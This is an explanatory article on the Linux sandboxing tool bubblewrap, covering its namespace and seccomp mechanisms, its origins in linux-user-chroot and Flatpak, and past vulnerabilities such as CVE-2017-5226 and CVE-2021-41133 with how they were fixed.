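# Bubblewrap: from Flatpak's setuid helper to an unprivileged sandbox for AI agents' shell commands

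## What does bubblewrap do, and which Linux features does it use?

Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that runs another program with a restricted view of the system. Depending on the options, that program may have access to only part of the usual directory tree, be unable to write to it, or have no network access. The executable is called `bwrap`. Bubblewrap began as a helper in xdg-app, a system for distributing desktop applications now called Flatpak, and became a separate project in 2016.

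Flatpak still starts its applications through bwrap, and other software now uses it too. According to Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements*, the glycin library runs image loaders under bwrap so that a malicious image that exploits a decoder flaw cannot attack the rest of the system. The game platform Steam uses bwrap to give some games a predictable set of shared libraries, which can differ from the host's, rather than for security. Coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs shell commands to do software work, are more recent users.

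Because its uses differ so much, bwrap comes without a security policy. According to Bubblewrap's README, the arguments alone determine how much protection a sandbox gives. The program that writes those arguments (the caller, from here on) has to decide what the confined program may access, and a caller that requests few restrictions gets little protection.

### Two commands

Alexander Larsson introduced the tool in a 2016 blog post, GNOME's *Using bubblewrap in xdg-app*, where he compared it to `sudo` and `chroot`: the user types `bwrap`, some options, and then the command to run. His first example was this:

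```
bwrap --ro-bind / / touch ~/foo
```

`touch` creates an empty file. Larsson tried to create one in his own home directory, where he had permission to do so, but the command failed with the error "Read-only file system". The option `--ro-bind` takes two paths, a source on the host and a destination in the sandbox. Both are `/`, the top of the directory tree, so the sandbox contained the same files at the same paths as the host, but the kernel (the core of the operating system) rejected every attempt to write to them. The command restricts little besides writing. Any other program run this way could still have read whatever Larsson could read, including private keys, and sent it over the network.

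The second example replaces the tree altogether:

```
bwrap --bind /some/chroot / /bin/sh
```

Here `/some/chroot` is a directory that holds a complete system, with its own `/bin` and `/usr`. The shell starts with that directory as its `/`, and the `/bin/sh` that runs is the copy inside it. The much older `chroot` command does the same, but only root, the administrator account, may use it. Larsson ran bwrap as an ordinary user. This command uses `--bind` where the first uses `--ro-bind`, so any changes the shell makes affect the real directory on the host.

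Both commands use bind mounts. Mounting attaches something, often a disk, at a location in the directory tree. According to Linux man-pages' *mount(2)*, it can also attach an existing directory or a single existing file, which is called a bind mount. A bind mount makes the same files reachable from both places, as Red Hat's *Sharing Mounts* describes, without copying them.

Bwrap starts every sandbox with an empty directory tree, so the confined program finds only what bwrap's options put there. The tree's root is a tmpfs, a filesystem that keeps its contents in memory, according to the Linux man-pages' *tmpfs(5)*. This root disappears when the last process in the sandbox exits. A caller can mount more tmpfs filesystems with `--tmpfs`, for instance to hide a directory by mounting an empty one over it.

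Bwrap applies filesystem operations in the order they appear on the command line. If a caller binds the whole system read-only and then binds one project directory writable, the program inside can write to the project. If the caller swaps the two options, the read-only tree covers the project directory and the program cannot write anywhere.

### Six kinds of namespace

The host's directory tree doesn't change, because bwrap does its mounting in a namespace. A namespace is a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own copy of one kind of system resource. Only processes in the namespace can see changes to the copy. Linux has eight kinds of namespace, according to the Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*, and six of them matter here.

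| Namespace | What the processes inside have to themselves | Effect in a sandbox | When bwrap creates one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | The set of mounts, and so the directory tree | Only the paths that the caller mounted exist | Always |
| PID | Process numbers | Processes outside are invisible | `--unshare-pid` |
| IPC | System V IPC objects and POSIX message queues, which programs on one machine use to exchange data | The host's shared memory and semaphores are out of reach | `--unshare-ipc` |
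| Network | Network devices, protocol stacks, ports | Only a loopback device exists, through which the sandbox can reach itself | `--unshare-net` |
| UTS | Hostname and NIS domain name | The sandbox can have its own hostname | `--unshare-uts` |
| User | User and group IDs, and capabilities | All IDs but the current user's and group's disappear | `--unshare-user`, and whenever bwrap runs without root's powers |

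Larsson's two commands use none of the optional namespaces, so the first left the network open. His post also has a longer example that runs a shell with no network, its own process numbers, and no host files except a read-only `/usr` and one piece of network configuration.

The options in Bubblewrap's manual page, *BWRAP(1)*, either cut the sandbox off from the host's network or give it full access. No option allows one website and blocks the rest, so a caller that wants partial access has to build it from other parts. Later uses of bwrap run into this limit.

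Programs such as `ps` learn about other processes from `/proc`, a directory that the kernel fills with information about them. A caller who wants a private process list therefore needs both `--unshare-pid` and `--proc`, which mounts a fresh `/proc` for the sandbox.

### Why an ordinary user cannot simply mount things

On older UNIX systems, root's processes bypassed all the kernel's permission checks, which applied to every other process. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's authority into separate powers called capabilities. For example, CAP_SYS_TIME permits setting the system clock, and CAP_SYS_MODULE permits loading code into the kernel.

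The capability that bwrap needs for almost everything it does is CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists the operations it covers, including mounting and unmounting, switching a process to a new root filesystem, setting the hostname, and creating every kind of namespace except user namespaces. The list is so long that, according to the same page, the capability could be called "the new root". Although bwrap is meant for ordinary users, their processes do not have this capability.

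The kernel withholds this even from users who would rearrange the directory tree only for their own processes, because they could use it to deceive setuid root programs. Setuid root is a file permission that makes a program start with root's powers whoever runs it; `sudo` works this way. Such a program has to trust the files it finds under `/etc`. Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that ordinary users may not call `chroot` because they could replace `/etc/passwd`, the list of accounts, for any process started inside. A setuid program that consulted the forged list would act on the attacker's data with root's authority.

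There are two ways round the problem, and bubblewrap has used both.

One option is to install bwrap setuid root. The kernel then starts it with root's powers, which bwrap uses to build the sandbox and gives up before the confined program runs. Some distributions installed it this way because ordinary users could not create user namespaces on their kernels. With this setup, a bug in bwrap may give root to anyone with an account on the machine.

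The other is a user namespace, which has its own user IDs and capabilities. Since Linux 3.8, a process has needed no privilege to create one. According to Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces* (2026), the process that creates it receives all capabilities inside the new namespace and has none in the one it came from. Bwrap can therefore start as an ordinary program and request a user namespace and a mount namespace together. The kernel creates the user namespace first, so the process already has CAP_SYS_ADMIN there when the kernel checks whether it may create the mount namespace. The new mount namespace belongs to the new user namespace, and the kernel checks for the capability in that owner whenever a process later tries to mount something.

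A process that has CAP_SYS_ADMIN only inside its user namespace can create bind mounts and mount tmpfs, `/proc` and a few other filesystems that the kernel generates itself. Since Linux 5.11 it can also mount overlayfs, which presents several directories as one. It cannot mount a filesystem from a disk, but bwrap has little need to, because its options work on directories that the host has already mounted.

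Bubblewrap now supports only the user-namespace method. The developers removed support for setuid builds in August 2026, according to Bubblewrap's *Release 0.12.0*, and bwrap now stops with an error if it has been made setuid root. Debian warns that neither bubblewrap nor Flatpak works on a system whose administrator has barred ordinary users from creating user namespaces.

### What a capability inside a user namespace does not allow

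A process that an ordinary user starts in a new user namespace holds all capabilities there, but these don't let it change settings shared by the whole machine. For example, the process has CAP_SYS_TIME but can't change the date. The machine has one calendar clock and no namespace has a copy of it, so the kernel requires the capability in the initial user namespace, the one that exists from boot. Hostnames do have a namespace, so if the process has also created its own UTS namespace, it can change the hostname, and the change affects only that namespace.

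Each user namespace has a table that maps the user IDs inside it to IDs outside, and an ordinary user who creates a namespace may map only their own ID. That user can appear inside as ID 0, root's number, but when the process opens a file, the kernel translates its ID back to the original before checking permissions. The capability CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE bypasses file permissions, but inside the namespace it works only on files whose owner and group are both mapped. Files that belong to the real root are not mapped, so the process gains no extra access to them.

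This does not protect the user's own files. The confined program runs as the user, so it can read their keys and documents. To prevent that, the caller has to leave those files out of the mounts or cover them with another mount.

The same table protects against the forged `/etc/passwd`. When a process in a user namespace starts a setuid program whose owner has no mapping there, the kernel ignores the setuid permission and runs the program with the user's existing identity. `sudo` would therefore read the forged file but run without real root authority.

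### Restrictions on the program once it runs

By default, bwrap leaves the confined program no capabilities, not even the local ones it uses to build the sandbox before the program starts. Bwrap also sets a process flag called no_new_privs, which stops the kernel from giving a process new powers when it starts a program, as normally happens with setuid programs, for example. Every child process inherits the flag, and no process can clear it. Bubblewrap uses the flag because setuid programs are the traditional way out of a chroot, according to its README. As a result, `sudo` does not work inside the sandbox.

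The flag only limits what a process can gain by starting a program. It doesn't restrict a process outside the sandbox that already has more power and accepts requests. The README warns about D-Bus, the message system through which Linux desktop programs and services call one another. If the caller binds a D-Bus socket into the sandbox, the program inside can use it to make systemd, the service manager outside, run commands. This removes much of the isolation that the namespaces provide.

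The last feature is the seccomp filter. Programs use system calls to request kernel operations such as opening a file, starting a process or sending data. A seccomp filter is a list of rules by which the kernel refuses chosen system calls from a process. Most programs use only a fraction of the kernel's many system calls, so the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* recommends filters as a way to shrink the part of the kernel that a program can reach. The program then cannot exploit bugs in the calls that the filter blocks.

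An ordinary user may install a seccomp filter only after setting no_new_privs. The filter stays in force when the process starts another program, so without this rule it could make a setuid program misbehave by blocking system calls that the program needs.

A seccomp filter can examine only a system call's number and the raw values of its arguments, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *seccomp filter.rst*, which states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". The filter cannot follow a pointer, an argument that gives only the memory address of the data. Programs pass a file's path to the kernel as a pointer, so a filter can forbid opening files altogether but cannot forbid opening one particular file. A sandbox therefore has to control access to individual files through its mounts.

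One good use of a seccomp filter in bwrap is blocking TIOCSTI, a terminal request that lets a program insert characters as though someone had typed them. A confined program that shares a terminal with the user's shell could use it to make that shell run a command outside the sandbox. Bubblewrap's manual page recommends either a filter against TIOCSTI or the `--new-session` option, which detaches the sandbox from the terminal. Bwrap does neither by default. It has no built-in filter, so the caller has to compile one and pass it in through `--seccomp`.

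## Why was bubblewrap split out of Flatpak, and what did each keep?

### A chroot for building software

Bubblewrap descends indirectly from a tool for compiling software. In December 2011, Colin Walters posted a short C program to the Linux kernel mailing list and asked readers to audit it. He wanted to avoid "host contamination", in which a build uses whatever libraries and headers are installed on the developer's machine, not just the ones its author chose. The usual remedy is to put the right files in a directory and run the build inside it with `chroot`, but only root may do that, and Walters did not want to compile software as root (Walters 2011, *chroot(2) and bind mounts as non-root*).

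His program was setuid root. It created a mount namespace, made the bind mounts the user had listed, changed the root directory, switched to the user's own ID and started the build. The options `--unshare-ipc`, `--unshare-pid` and `--unshare-net` gave the build further namespaces, and bwrap still has options with those names.

Walters also had to deal with the old objection to letting ordinary users call `chroot`. A user could hard-link a setuid program into the new directory, next to a doctored copy of the C library, and the program would then load the attacker's code with root privileges. Walters solved this with a 2008 kernel change that let a process turn off, for itself and its children, the rule that gives capabilities to programs running as root. His program turned the rule off and locked the setting before it started the build.

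Walters wrote in a comment at the top of the source file that he believed the program did not allow privilege escalation, even when combined with the usual software on a typical distribution. Bubblewrap's README contains almost the same sentence, with the belief attributed to the maintainers.

Walters suggested adding the program to util-linux, the package that contains `mount`, but it became a separate tool, linux-user-chroot. In August 2012 he made it set no_new_privs, a flag that was new to the kernel. In *linux-user-chroot 2012.2*, Walters (2012) wrote that he knew of no security hole the flag closed, because the tool already mounted the root directory with an option that disables setuid programs. He added it anyway, "belt and suspenders as they say", and said the tool was mainly for build systems.

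In September 2015, the tool had its first real feature release in two years. Walters (2015), in *linux-user-chroot v2015.1*, announced two optional restrictions: a minimal set of device files and a first seccomp filter. He still knew of no other project that offered ordinary users the same set of container features.

Walters also sent the news to the mailing list of Project Atomic, a Red Hat effort to build operating systems around containers. He included an alias from his workstation that ran `make` through linux-user-chroot with no network, private process numbers and the seccomp filter. The alias kept the host's `/` as the root directory and made nothing read-only, so a malicious build could still have read and changed his files.

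### The helper in xdg-app

Alexander Larsson needed the same kernel features to distribute desktop applications. A Linux application normally relies on libraries from the distribution, and these differ between distributions. Larsson's first attempt to solve this was Glick, released in 2007, which packed an application into a single file with whichever libraries its developer chose to include. The kernel had no usable container features yet, so Glick depended on FUSE, which lets an ordinary program supply a filesystem, and on "some weird hacks", as he recalled in *flatpak a history* (2018). Glick 2, released in 2011, used namespaces but still took the core libraries from the host, so an application could work on one distribution and fail on another.

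Xdg-app solved this with runtimes, which are sets of common libraries that it downloads separately from applications and uses in place of the host's libraries when an application runs. Many applications can share a runtime, so a security update to it reaches all of them. Larsson traced runtimes, sandboxing and portals to discussions at a GNOME developers' meeting in Brussels in 2013. Work on xdg-app began in December 2014, and Flatpak's timeline dates version 0.1 to March 2015. Larsson's history dates the first version to 2014, but in reply to a reader he accepted that the first public release was probably in 2015.

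A small separate program, `xdg-app-helper`, built the sandbox and started the application in it. McVittie (2016) wrote in *Bug#823548*, his request to package bubblewrap for Debian, that bubblewrap came from xdg-app-helper, which came from linux-user-chroot. The README gives the same history but describes the link to linux-user-chroot as distant. The helper did for desktop applications what Walters's linux-user-chroot did for builds, but its job was harder. A build sandbox mostly has to keep stray files out of the build, whereas a desktop sandbox has to protect the user's files from an application the user may not trust.

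### Why it became a separate project

Larsson announced bubblewrap on his GNOME blog on 29 April 2016. He wrote that the helper had many uses besides desktop applications. A developer could use it to keep the host's files out of a build, and someone running an unprivileged service could use it to reduce the service's privileges further. But the helper "was a bit too tied to xdg-app", so the developers used its code to start a more generic and minimal project under Project Atomic. Larsson switched xdg-app to the new program the same day. xdg-app carried its own copy of bubblewrap's source until enough distributions had a usable package. According to the README, bubblewrap got its name because bwrap runs as the application's parent, and so wraps it, and forms a protective layer around it.

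On 5 May, Walters (2016) argued in *Introducing bubblewrap* that different projects should share one setuid sandboxing program. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and CentOS 7 did not let ordinary users create user namespaces, so on those systems a program that built sandboxes for them had to be setuid root. Desktop software and build systems needed such a program, and Walters wanted it for rpm-ostree, a tool that assembles operating-system images from RPM packages. If they all used bubblewrap, reviewers would have only one piece of setuid code to check. Walters recommended it to anyone who wanted "a peer-reviewed setuid binary", but admitted that no security team had yet reviewed it rigorously and that the developers had moved the code into Project Atomic without public discussion.

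Bubblewrap's developers argue in the README that a small setuid program is much easier to audit. They contrast bubblewrap with Firejail, another sandboxing tool, which is setuid root and contains a lot of desktop-specific code, such as code for PulseAudio, a program that handles sound. Bubblewrap has no PulseAudio code, because its developers think work such as filtering PulseAudio belongs in an unprivileged process. They also say that Flatpak resembled Firejail before the split. The split was therefore a security measure as well as a way to share code, because it took desktop code out of the program that ran with root's powers.

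Sandstorm, a platform for hosting web applications, had its own sandbox. Walters thought it could make sense for the project to switch to bubblewrap. Kenton Varda of Sandstorm agreed in principle but judged that the work of switching outweighed the practical benefits.

A few hours after Walters announced bubblewrap, Josh Berkus proposed a contest on the same mailing list, with prizes for anyone who could break out of it. Walters replied the next day that developers should at some point hold the same contest for user namespaces. He expected even conservative users to accept user namespaces eventually and did not want bubblewrap to delay that. He thought the biggest advantage of user namespaces was that a container could create another container inside itself, which bubblewrap could not really offer.

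Xdg-app became Flatpak in the same weeks. Larsson had chosen "xdg-app" for the first commit without much thought, and on 9 May he renamed everything in the source repository (Larsson, 2016, *Renamed to flatpak in git*). Flatpak 0.6.0, the first release under the new name, came out on 18 May. Larsson (2016) listed the switch from xdg-app-helper to an included copy of bubblewrap among its changes.

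Bubblewrap's first release, 0.1.0, followed on 2 June, and Walters (2016) labelled it unstable in *bubblewrap 0.1.0*. The release notes, *Release 0.1.0*, urge linux-user-chroot users to migrate at once. They repeat that bubblewrap has had no serious formal security review, but add that several maintainers believe it is at least as secure as linux-user-chroot. They list 152 commits, 95 by Larsson and 28 by Walters.

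That August, bubblewrap gained a use outside the desktop when Scrivano (2016) announced *bwrap-oci*, a tool that converts container configurations in the Open Container Initiative's industry-standard format to bwrap command lines. The same container image could then run as a system service through a tool for root, or through bwrap for an ordinary user.

### Mechanism in bwrap, policy in the caller

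After the split, bubblewrap kept the code that creates namespaces and mounts, and Flatpak kept the decisions about which ones an application should get. Bubblewrap's security policy, SECURITY.md, likewise makes the caller responsible for defining the security model, whether that is Flatpak or "an ad-hoc script".

Simon McVittie, who packages both Bubblewrap and Flatpak for Debian, wrote on a mailing list that a bwrap sandbox can be "secure but limited, insecure but versatile, or anywhere in between" (Openwall, 2024). When another participant in the discussion posted a short bwrap command, McVittie replied that it was not a security boundary because it made no attempt to restrict access to the host's files. He wrote that command lines that provide a real boundary and still let the program do something useful are much longer.

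The developers distinguish two kinds of callers. Some use bubblewrap to protect the system from the program inside the sandbox, while others use it only to change which files the program finds at which paths. Glycin, the image-loading library, uses it for protection, and Steam uses it to give its games a predictable set of libraries.

This difference matters when a setup step fails before the confined program starts. For example, bwrap may fail to remount a directory with the restrictions that the caller requested. If the caller needs protection, bwrap has to stop, because the program might otherwise gain access that the caller meant to deny. But a game that only needs different libraries can still run. Since version 0.12.0 (August 2026), a caller that doesn't need protection can pass `--not-a-security-boundary` to let Bubblewrap continue after some of these failures.

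SECURITY.md also states that bwrap is not a barrier between the user who runs it and the operating system, since a malicious user could write a tool that does the same things. That argument does not apply to setuid installations, where bwrap has more privileges than its user.

Sometimes a caller cannot carry out its policy with bwrap's existing options. In August 2024, Flatpak's developers had to fix a flaw in Flatpak, CVE-2024-42472. According to Debian's package changelog (2026), they could not do so without a race condition that an attacker might exploit, so bubblewrap 0.10.0 added `--bind-fd`. This option lets the caller pass a file or directory it has already opened, so nobody can swap it for another between the caller's check and bwrap's mount.

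### What Flatpak adds when it starts an application

When a user starts an application, Flatpak reads the application's metadata file, works out which permissions it has and writes a bwrap command line. For an imaginary text editor with no network permission, and with most of the options left out, the command would look roughly like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind RUNTIME /usr \
      --ro-bind APP /app \
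      --bind ~/.var/app/org.example.Editor ~/.var/app/org.example.Editor \
      --proc /proc \
      --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      --ro-bind PROXY_SOCKET /run/flatpak/bus \
      --unshare-user --disable-userns \
      --seccomp 11 \
      -- editor
```

The words in capitals stand for paths on the host. In the sandbox, the runtime appears as `/usr`, in place of the host's `/usr`, and the editor's own files appear as `/app`. Both `/usr` and `/app` are read-only, so the editor cannot alter its own code or the libraries it shares with other applications.

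The editor can write to one directory under `~/.var/app`, which Flatpak reserves for its settings and data. The rest of the home directory is absent unless the editor has permission to use it, so by default the editor can't access other applications' files or the user's keys.

An application's packagers declare its permissions in advance, and the user can override them. Permissions can cover the network, the display, sound, devices or particular directories, and Flatpak applies each one by adding or omitting bwrap options. If the editor had network permission, Flatpak would omit `--unshare-net`. Like bwrap itself, Flatpak can only allow all network access or none.

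McVittie (2024) expected Flatpak to refuse to start an application if the kernel cannot create the network namespace that the application's declaration calls for, which is safer than starting it with network access. Flatpak does not judge whether a permission is wise, so if a packager asks for the whole home directory, the application gets it and the user's files lose most of their protection.

Desktop applications need D-Bus, but a direct connection would let them run commands outside the sandbox through systemd. Flatpak therefore runs `xdg-dbus-proxy` outside the editor's sandbox and exposes only the proxy's socket inside. The proxy forwards messages to services the editor has permission to use and blocks the rest. Bubblewrap has no code for D-Bus, and its README recommends the same proxy to other callers.

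Flatpak also compiles a seccomp filter and passes it to bwrap as an open file, number 11 in the example. The filter is a deny-list, so it blocks the system calls it lists and allows all others. The blocked calls include those that create namespaces or mounts. When Flatpak applications need something outside the sandbox, they use portals, which are services on the host that carry out single requests, such as opening a file the user picks.

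The two dashes before `editor` mark the end of bwrap's own options. In April 2024, Flatpak's developers fixed a flaw at this point in the command line. An application could ask a portal to create a launcher for it and give an executable name that looked like a bwrap option. When the launcher ran, bwrap read the name as an option, and Flatpak's release notes describe the result as a sandbox escape. The mistake was in the command line Flatpak had written, which bwrap followed correctly.

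### CVE-2017-5226: typing into the user's terminal

A Flatpak application launched from a shell used to stay connected to the shell's terminal. It could therefore use TIOCSTI, the request that inserts characters into a terminal, to make the shell run a command outside the sandbox.

The developers first fixed this in bubblewrap. In January 2017 they made it always call `setsid()` before running the confined program. That call starts a new session with no controlling terminal, so the program has no terminal to insert characters into. The change also broke interactive shells inside a sandbox, because they lost job control, the ability to pause and resume programs from the keyboard.

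According to Debian's changelog, the package got the unconditional call on 9 January and made it optional on 18 January. Version 0.1.7 then replaced the call with an option, `--new-session`. In the release notes, bubblewrap's developers recommend using this option where the caller can, and otherwise another defence, such as a seccomp filter.

Flatpak uses the filter. Programs pass the number TIOCSTI directly to the kernel, so a filter can block it while the application keeps its terminal for everything else. Debian marked its new bubblewrap package as incompatible with Flatpak versions that lacked the filter, because the two together would have reopened the hole. Bubblewrap's developers also changed bwrap to install the filter at the very end of setup. Before that, every caller's filter had to allow the system calls that bwrap still needed.

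SECURITY.md classes CVE-2017-5226 as a vulnerability in Flatpak. That is reasonable, because bwrap cannot detect whether a sandbox is meant for an interactive shell, and only the caller can choose between the two defences. But bwrap does not warn a caller that chooses neither. Flatpak's developers learned of the problem from a vulnerability report, and someone writing a short script can easily miss it.

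### CVE-2021-41133: replacing the file that identifies an application

Flatpak puts a file in every sandbox, `/.flatpak-info`, that records the application's ID. A service on the host that receives a request from a sandbox can read the file to find out which application sent it. Jordan, a participant in the 2024 mailing-list discussion, explained that portals grant permissions by this ID, so an application that could replace the file could impersonate Firefox.

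The application cannot edit `/.flatpak-info`, which is read-only. But a process that creates a user namespace holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN inside it, and if it also creates a mount namespace, it can mount a different file over the original. A service that then inspects the process reads the forged file.

Flatpak's seccomp filter was supposed to prevent this by blocking the necessary system calls. But Linux had since gained newer calls for handling mounts, and the deny-list did not include them. An anonymous reporter discovered the gap. Flatpak's October 2021 advisory, reprinted in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2021/VULN529* (2021), says that an application could substitute its own version of the file or make it disappear. Without the file, a service on the host would treat the application as an ordinary, unsandboxed program.

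The flaw affected services that an application contacts directly through a socket, such as the Wayland display system and PipeWire, which handles sound and video. It did not affect D-Bus services, because applications reach them through `xdg-dbus-proxy` and cannot change which files the proxy sees.

Flatpak's developers first extended the deny-list. They also had to choose which error a refused call should return. In a patch that CentOS carries, McVittie explained that libraries often treat EPERM ("operation not permitted") as fatal. If the kernel instead returns the error for a call that does not exist, the library can fall back on an older call, as it would on an older kernel.

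The stricter filter in the first fix broke some applications, among them Steam and those that use NVIDIA's proprietary drivers. Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-41133* (2021) lists the flaw as fixed in Flatpak 1.10.4 and 1.12.0, while the advisory names 1.10.5 and 1.12.1, which contain a further change that made these applications work again. That change also weakened the filter, which no longer blocks system calls unknown to the installed version of libseccomp, the library that compiles the filter. On a machine with a new kernel and an old libseccomp, the newest calls therefore get through, so the advisory recommends a libseccomp at least as recent as the kernel.

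A deny-list of system calls falls out of date whenever the kernel adds a new call. The advisory mentions two better solutions, an allow-list or some other way to block new namespaces. Bubblewrap 0.8.0, released in February 2023, added the second with the option `--disable-userns`. It uses the kernel setting `user.max_user_namespaces`, which limits how many user namespaces can exist inside a given one. According to the manual text that Openwall preserves, bwrap sets the limit to 1 in the sandbox's user namespace and then enters another user namespace inside it. That uses up the allowance, and a process in the inner namespace cannot raise the limit in the outer one. The kernel then refuses to create another user namespace for the application, whichever system call it uses.

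According to Debian's changelog, McVittie moved version 0.8.0 into Debian's main development branch at the end of February 2023 so that Debian 12 would include the option in case someone reported another vulnerability like Flatpak's CVE-2021-41133. Griffis (2023) proposed the option for WebKit, the browser engine, in the same week. He expected it to be more robust than filtering system calls and to make some classes of exploit impossible.

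Flatpak adopted the option in version 1.15.6, a development release of November 2023, and kept its seccomp filter as well. McVittie thought using both was possibly redundant but preferred to be safe. The option does not work when bwrap is setuid root, so systems that still used that mode could not use it.

Blocking user namespaces stops programs inside the sandbox from using them to build sandboxes of their own. A browser, for example, cannot put its page-rendering processes in user namespaces. Flatpak instead has a portal through which an application can ask for a second, tighter sandbox, which Flatpak builds on the host with another call to bwrap.

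## Why was bubblewrap installed setuid root, and how was that mode contained?

Bubblewrap inherited its setuid mode from linux-user-chroot, which Walters wrote before Linux 3.8 let ordinary users create user namespaces. When bubblewrap became a separate project in 2016, several distributions still did not let ordinary users create them.

### The distributions that held back

In *Thoughts on tightening up user namespace creation*, the kernel developer Andy Lutomirski (2016) listed Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Arch Linux and Ubuntu as distributions that disabled user namespaces. Serge Hallyn, who worked on Ubuntu's kernel, corrected him: Ubuntu had a setting to restrict them but left it off. Hallyn thought Lutomirski might mean Debian, whose kernel still carried an old patch of Hallyn's that turned unprivileged user namespaces off by default. Hallyn (2013) had called the patch short-term. He considered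 the use of user namespaces by ordinary users an intended feature, but wanted a fail-safe in case someone found security problems. Debian kept the restriction until Debian 11, according to its notes on bubblewrap.

In early 2016, an unprivileged bwrap would have failed on RHEL 7 and Debian as soon as it tried to create its namespaces. McVittie (2016), in *bubblewrap LPE*, concluded that bwrap had to be setuid root to be useful on those systems. LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, judged in early 2016 that distributions' reluctance had largely passed, which was true of Ubuntu but not of RHEL 7 or Debian.

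Existing container tools were no substitute because they ran as root. In GNOME's *The flatpak security model*, Larsson gave a one-line Docker command that mounts the host's whole directory tree in a container and opens a root shell on it. Anyone allowed to use Docker could therefore become root on the host.

Readers of Walters's announcement discussed two other designs. The first was to give bwrap file capabilities, which grant a program only specific privileges when it starts. Daniel Walsh of Red Hat replied that this gained little because bubblewrap needed CAP_SYS_ADMIN anyway. McVittie later made the same point, and newer versions of bwrap refuse to run with file capabilities. The second was a small privileged service that would set up containers on request. Walsh agreed that such a service is sometimes better than a setuid program, but doubted that anyone could make one as clean and as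 easy for security researchers to test as bubblewrap.

### What user namespaces exposed

Lutomirski worried that user namespaces might let users gain privileges by confusing some other part of the system, expose much more kernel code to ordinary users, and give them new ways to exhaust kernel resources. He doubted that developers would ever fully fix the exposure of kernel code.

Before user namespaces, only root could call much of the kernel's code. Memory errors in that code mattered less because root already controls the machine. An ordinary user who creates a user namespace gains capabilities inside it and can use them to call some of that code. LWN described a case from early 2016 in which a user created mount and user namespaces, mounted overlayfs inside them, and exploited a hole in overlayfs to create a setuid root program. The program also worked outside the namespaces, so the user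 became root.

Bubblewrap's README uses another example, CVE-2016-3135, which concerns iptables, the interface through which an administrator gives the kernel its firewall rules. In March 2016, Google's Project Zero, a security research team, reported that a request to replace a table of rules could corrupt kernel memory. Steve Beattie (2016), in *CVE Request*, pointed out that the report contained two flaws, which probably needed separate identifiers. CVE-2016-3135 is the one the report mentions only in passing.

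According to NVD's *CVE-2016-3135 Detail*, the flaw is an integer overflow in the kernel function that allocates memory for the table, and it affects 32-bit kernels up to version 4.5.2. A sum too large for a 32-bit number wraps round to a small one, so the kernel reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-3135* (2016) credits Ben Hawkes with the discovery and reports that an ordinary user could crash the machine or possibly run code as administrator.

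The kernel accepts a new table only from a process that holds CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability for configuring networks, over the relevant network namespace. Without user namespaces, normally only root holds it. With them, a user can create a user namespace and a network namespace together, hold CAP_NET_ADMIN there, and send a malformed table. The rules would apply only inside that namespace, but the kernel would corrupt its own memory, which all namespaces share.

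Bubblewrap's README calls CVE-2016-3135 a local root vulnerability "introduced by userns". This is slightly imprecise, because the flaw was in the firewall code and user namespaces only let ordinary users reach it. The CVE also covers only the 32-bit flaw. Neither detail affects the README's argument, because the main flaw in the same vulnerability report was also reachable by ordinary users through user namespaces.

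Kees Cook, who worked on security for Chrome OS, posted the Project Zero report to Lutomirski's discussion as further evidence. He said the increase in exposed code was substantial and wanted a way to turn off user namespaces system-wide. Hallyn replied that he could just as well list flaws in KVM, Unix sockets or SCTP. Cook answered that an administrator could leave the KVM and SCTP modules unloaded but had no similar way to disable user namespaces. He added that the latest Unix socket flaws he could find dated from 2013 and 2010.

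Hallyn accepted that the problem was real, but blamed flaws in the implementation and expected developers to work through them. Cook also expected improvement, but wanted the switch in the meantime for systems that did not need user namespaces. Cook (2016), in *sysctl*, had proposed one in January. According to Cook, the kernel developer Eric Biederman refused it and asked for finer controls. Biederman preferred a limit on how many user namespaces each user could create. The kernel later gained `user.max_user_namespaces`, and Debian now recommends setting it to 0 to disable user namespaces.

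### A setuid version of part of the feature

Walters suggested in the same discussion that the kernel could allow user namespaces only to processes with CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Developers could then write setuid programs that offered users some user namespace features but not, for example, CAP_NET_ADMIN. Hallyn thought this would be terrible, because every program that needed user namespaces would have to hold all of CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

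Bubblewrap's developers accepted that drawback. According to its README, the program "could be viewed as setuid implementation of a *subset* of user namespaces". Setuid bwrap holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN and uses it to perform a short list of operations for its caller. It also holds CAP_NET_ADMIN, which it uses to start the loopback device in a new network namespace. It has no option that passes firewall rules to the kernel, and it gives the confined program no capabilities, so neither of the flaws Project Zero described was reachable through it.

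Larsson therefore considered the setuid helper "in many ways" safer than user namespaces. That holds only on machines where ordinary users cannot create user namespaces, because otherwise an attacker does not need bwrap. The claim also depends on bwrap having no serious bugs, and researchers later found some.

The project's security policy sets a looser standard. Setuid mode was meant to let a malicious local user do no more than a kernel with unprivileged user namespaces would allow. An administrator who had turned those namespaces off because of flaws like CVE-2016-3135 would want more protection than that, and would get it only because bwrap leaves some features out. According to the README, bubblewrap may also make it easier for a logged-in user to launch denial-of-service attacks, which was part of Lutomirski's third worry.

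### Giving up root step by step

A later version of Bubblewrap's source, which CentOS packaged, gives up root's powers in stages, and comments in the code explain why.

A Linux process has several user IDs. The real ID identifies the user who started it, and the effective ID determines most of what it may do. The filesystem ID, or fsuid, determines which files it may open and normally equals the effective ID. When an ordinary user starts a setuid root program, the real ID is the user's, and the effective and filesystem IDs are 0, which is root's ID.

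Bwrap first sets its fsuid to the user's ID. The call that does this cannot properly report an error, so bwrap repeats the call to read the value back and stops if it is wrong. From then on, bwrap still counts as root for most purposes but opens files as the user, so it cannot read `/etc/shadow`, which holds password hashes, unless the user can.

Bwrap then drops all but six capabilities. It keeps CAP_SYS_ADMIN, CAP_NET_ADMIN, CAP_SYS_CHROOT for changing the root directory, CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID for changing its own user and group IDs, and CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which it needs to find out which namespaces another process is in. If it had kept CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, which bypasses file permissions, the changed fsuid would have offered little protection. Bwrap also sets no_new_privs before it reads the command line.

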